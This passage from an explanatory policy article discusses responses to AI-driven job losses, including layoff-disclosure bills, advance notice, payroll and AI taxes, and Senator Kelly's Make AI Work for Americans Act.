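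The federal version is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on 5 November 2025. According to U.S. Congress' *S. 3108* (2025), it went to the Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions. According to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026), it would require quarterly reports on layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled vacancies due to AI. House members introduced their own version in June 2026.

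Both proposals, like New York's form, rely on employers to judge the cause. They would still be more useful, because a company would have to give a number that researchers could compare with its payroll.

Advance notice helps workers more than disclosure does. If the analyst's firm has to keep paying her for 60 days, she gets about $14,800, more than the cap on wage insurance, and can look for a job while she still has one. In Sweden, where some workers become entitled to longer notice at 55, those just over that age seem to have found better-paid jobs than those just under it. Notice could help her in the same way whatever the reason for the layoff.

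### Taxing labour less and AI more

American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $6,885 a year for an analyst on $90,000, and nothing comparable on software. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% overall, and software and equipment at about 5% after tax cuts in 2017. They calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. That figure comes from a model, and no country has tried the change. In July 2025 Congress moved the other way by permanently allowing firms to deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year.

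Lower payroll taxes would mainly discourage automation that barely pays for itself. Removing the $6,885 tax would not have stopped the firm from replacing its analyst with $25,000 of software and a colleague's time, because it would still have saved $65,000 a year. Acemoglu and colleagues would probably accept this, since they mainly object to machines that replace people without being much better. But the better AI gets, the less a moderate change in payroll taxes can protect jobs.

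A tax on AI use would not protect her job either, unless it was enormous. At 10%, the firm would pay $1,500 a year on its $15,000 of software. But the tax could raise a lot of money. If twenty firms bought the same software for every analyst who lost her job, it would raise $30,000 a year, enough to pay for her two years of uncapped wage insurance. Nineteen of those firms would have displaced nobody. Some people would say that these firms gain from AI and can afford to share the gains, while others would think it unfair to tax a council that uses AI to help its translators. A tax on profits avoids this problem but also collects money from companies that made their profits in other ways.

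Firms could also avoid a tax on the sale of AI services by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers. To prevent this, the government would have to tax the computers too, including those used for other work such as weather forecasting.

In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would tax large technology companies to fund training, paid work that leads to a qualification and a stronger safety net. Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes Al Sharpton, the civil rights leader, as saying that companies profiting from AI "have an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". Jason Goldman, a former White House official, makes the more practical argument that the cost should not fall on workers alone. Either argument could justify the tax,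 but the choice affects who should get the money. If the companies owe a debt to displaced workers, the money should go to those workers, who would have to be identified. If the tax is justified by the companies' ability to pay, the money can go to anyone who needs a job, including graduates who were never displaced.

Congress had passed none of these federal bills by early December 2026. Any it hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.
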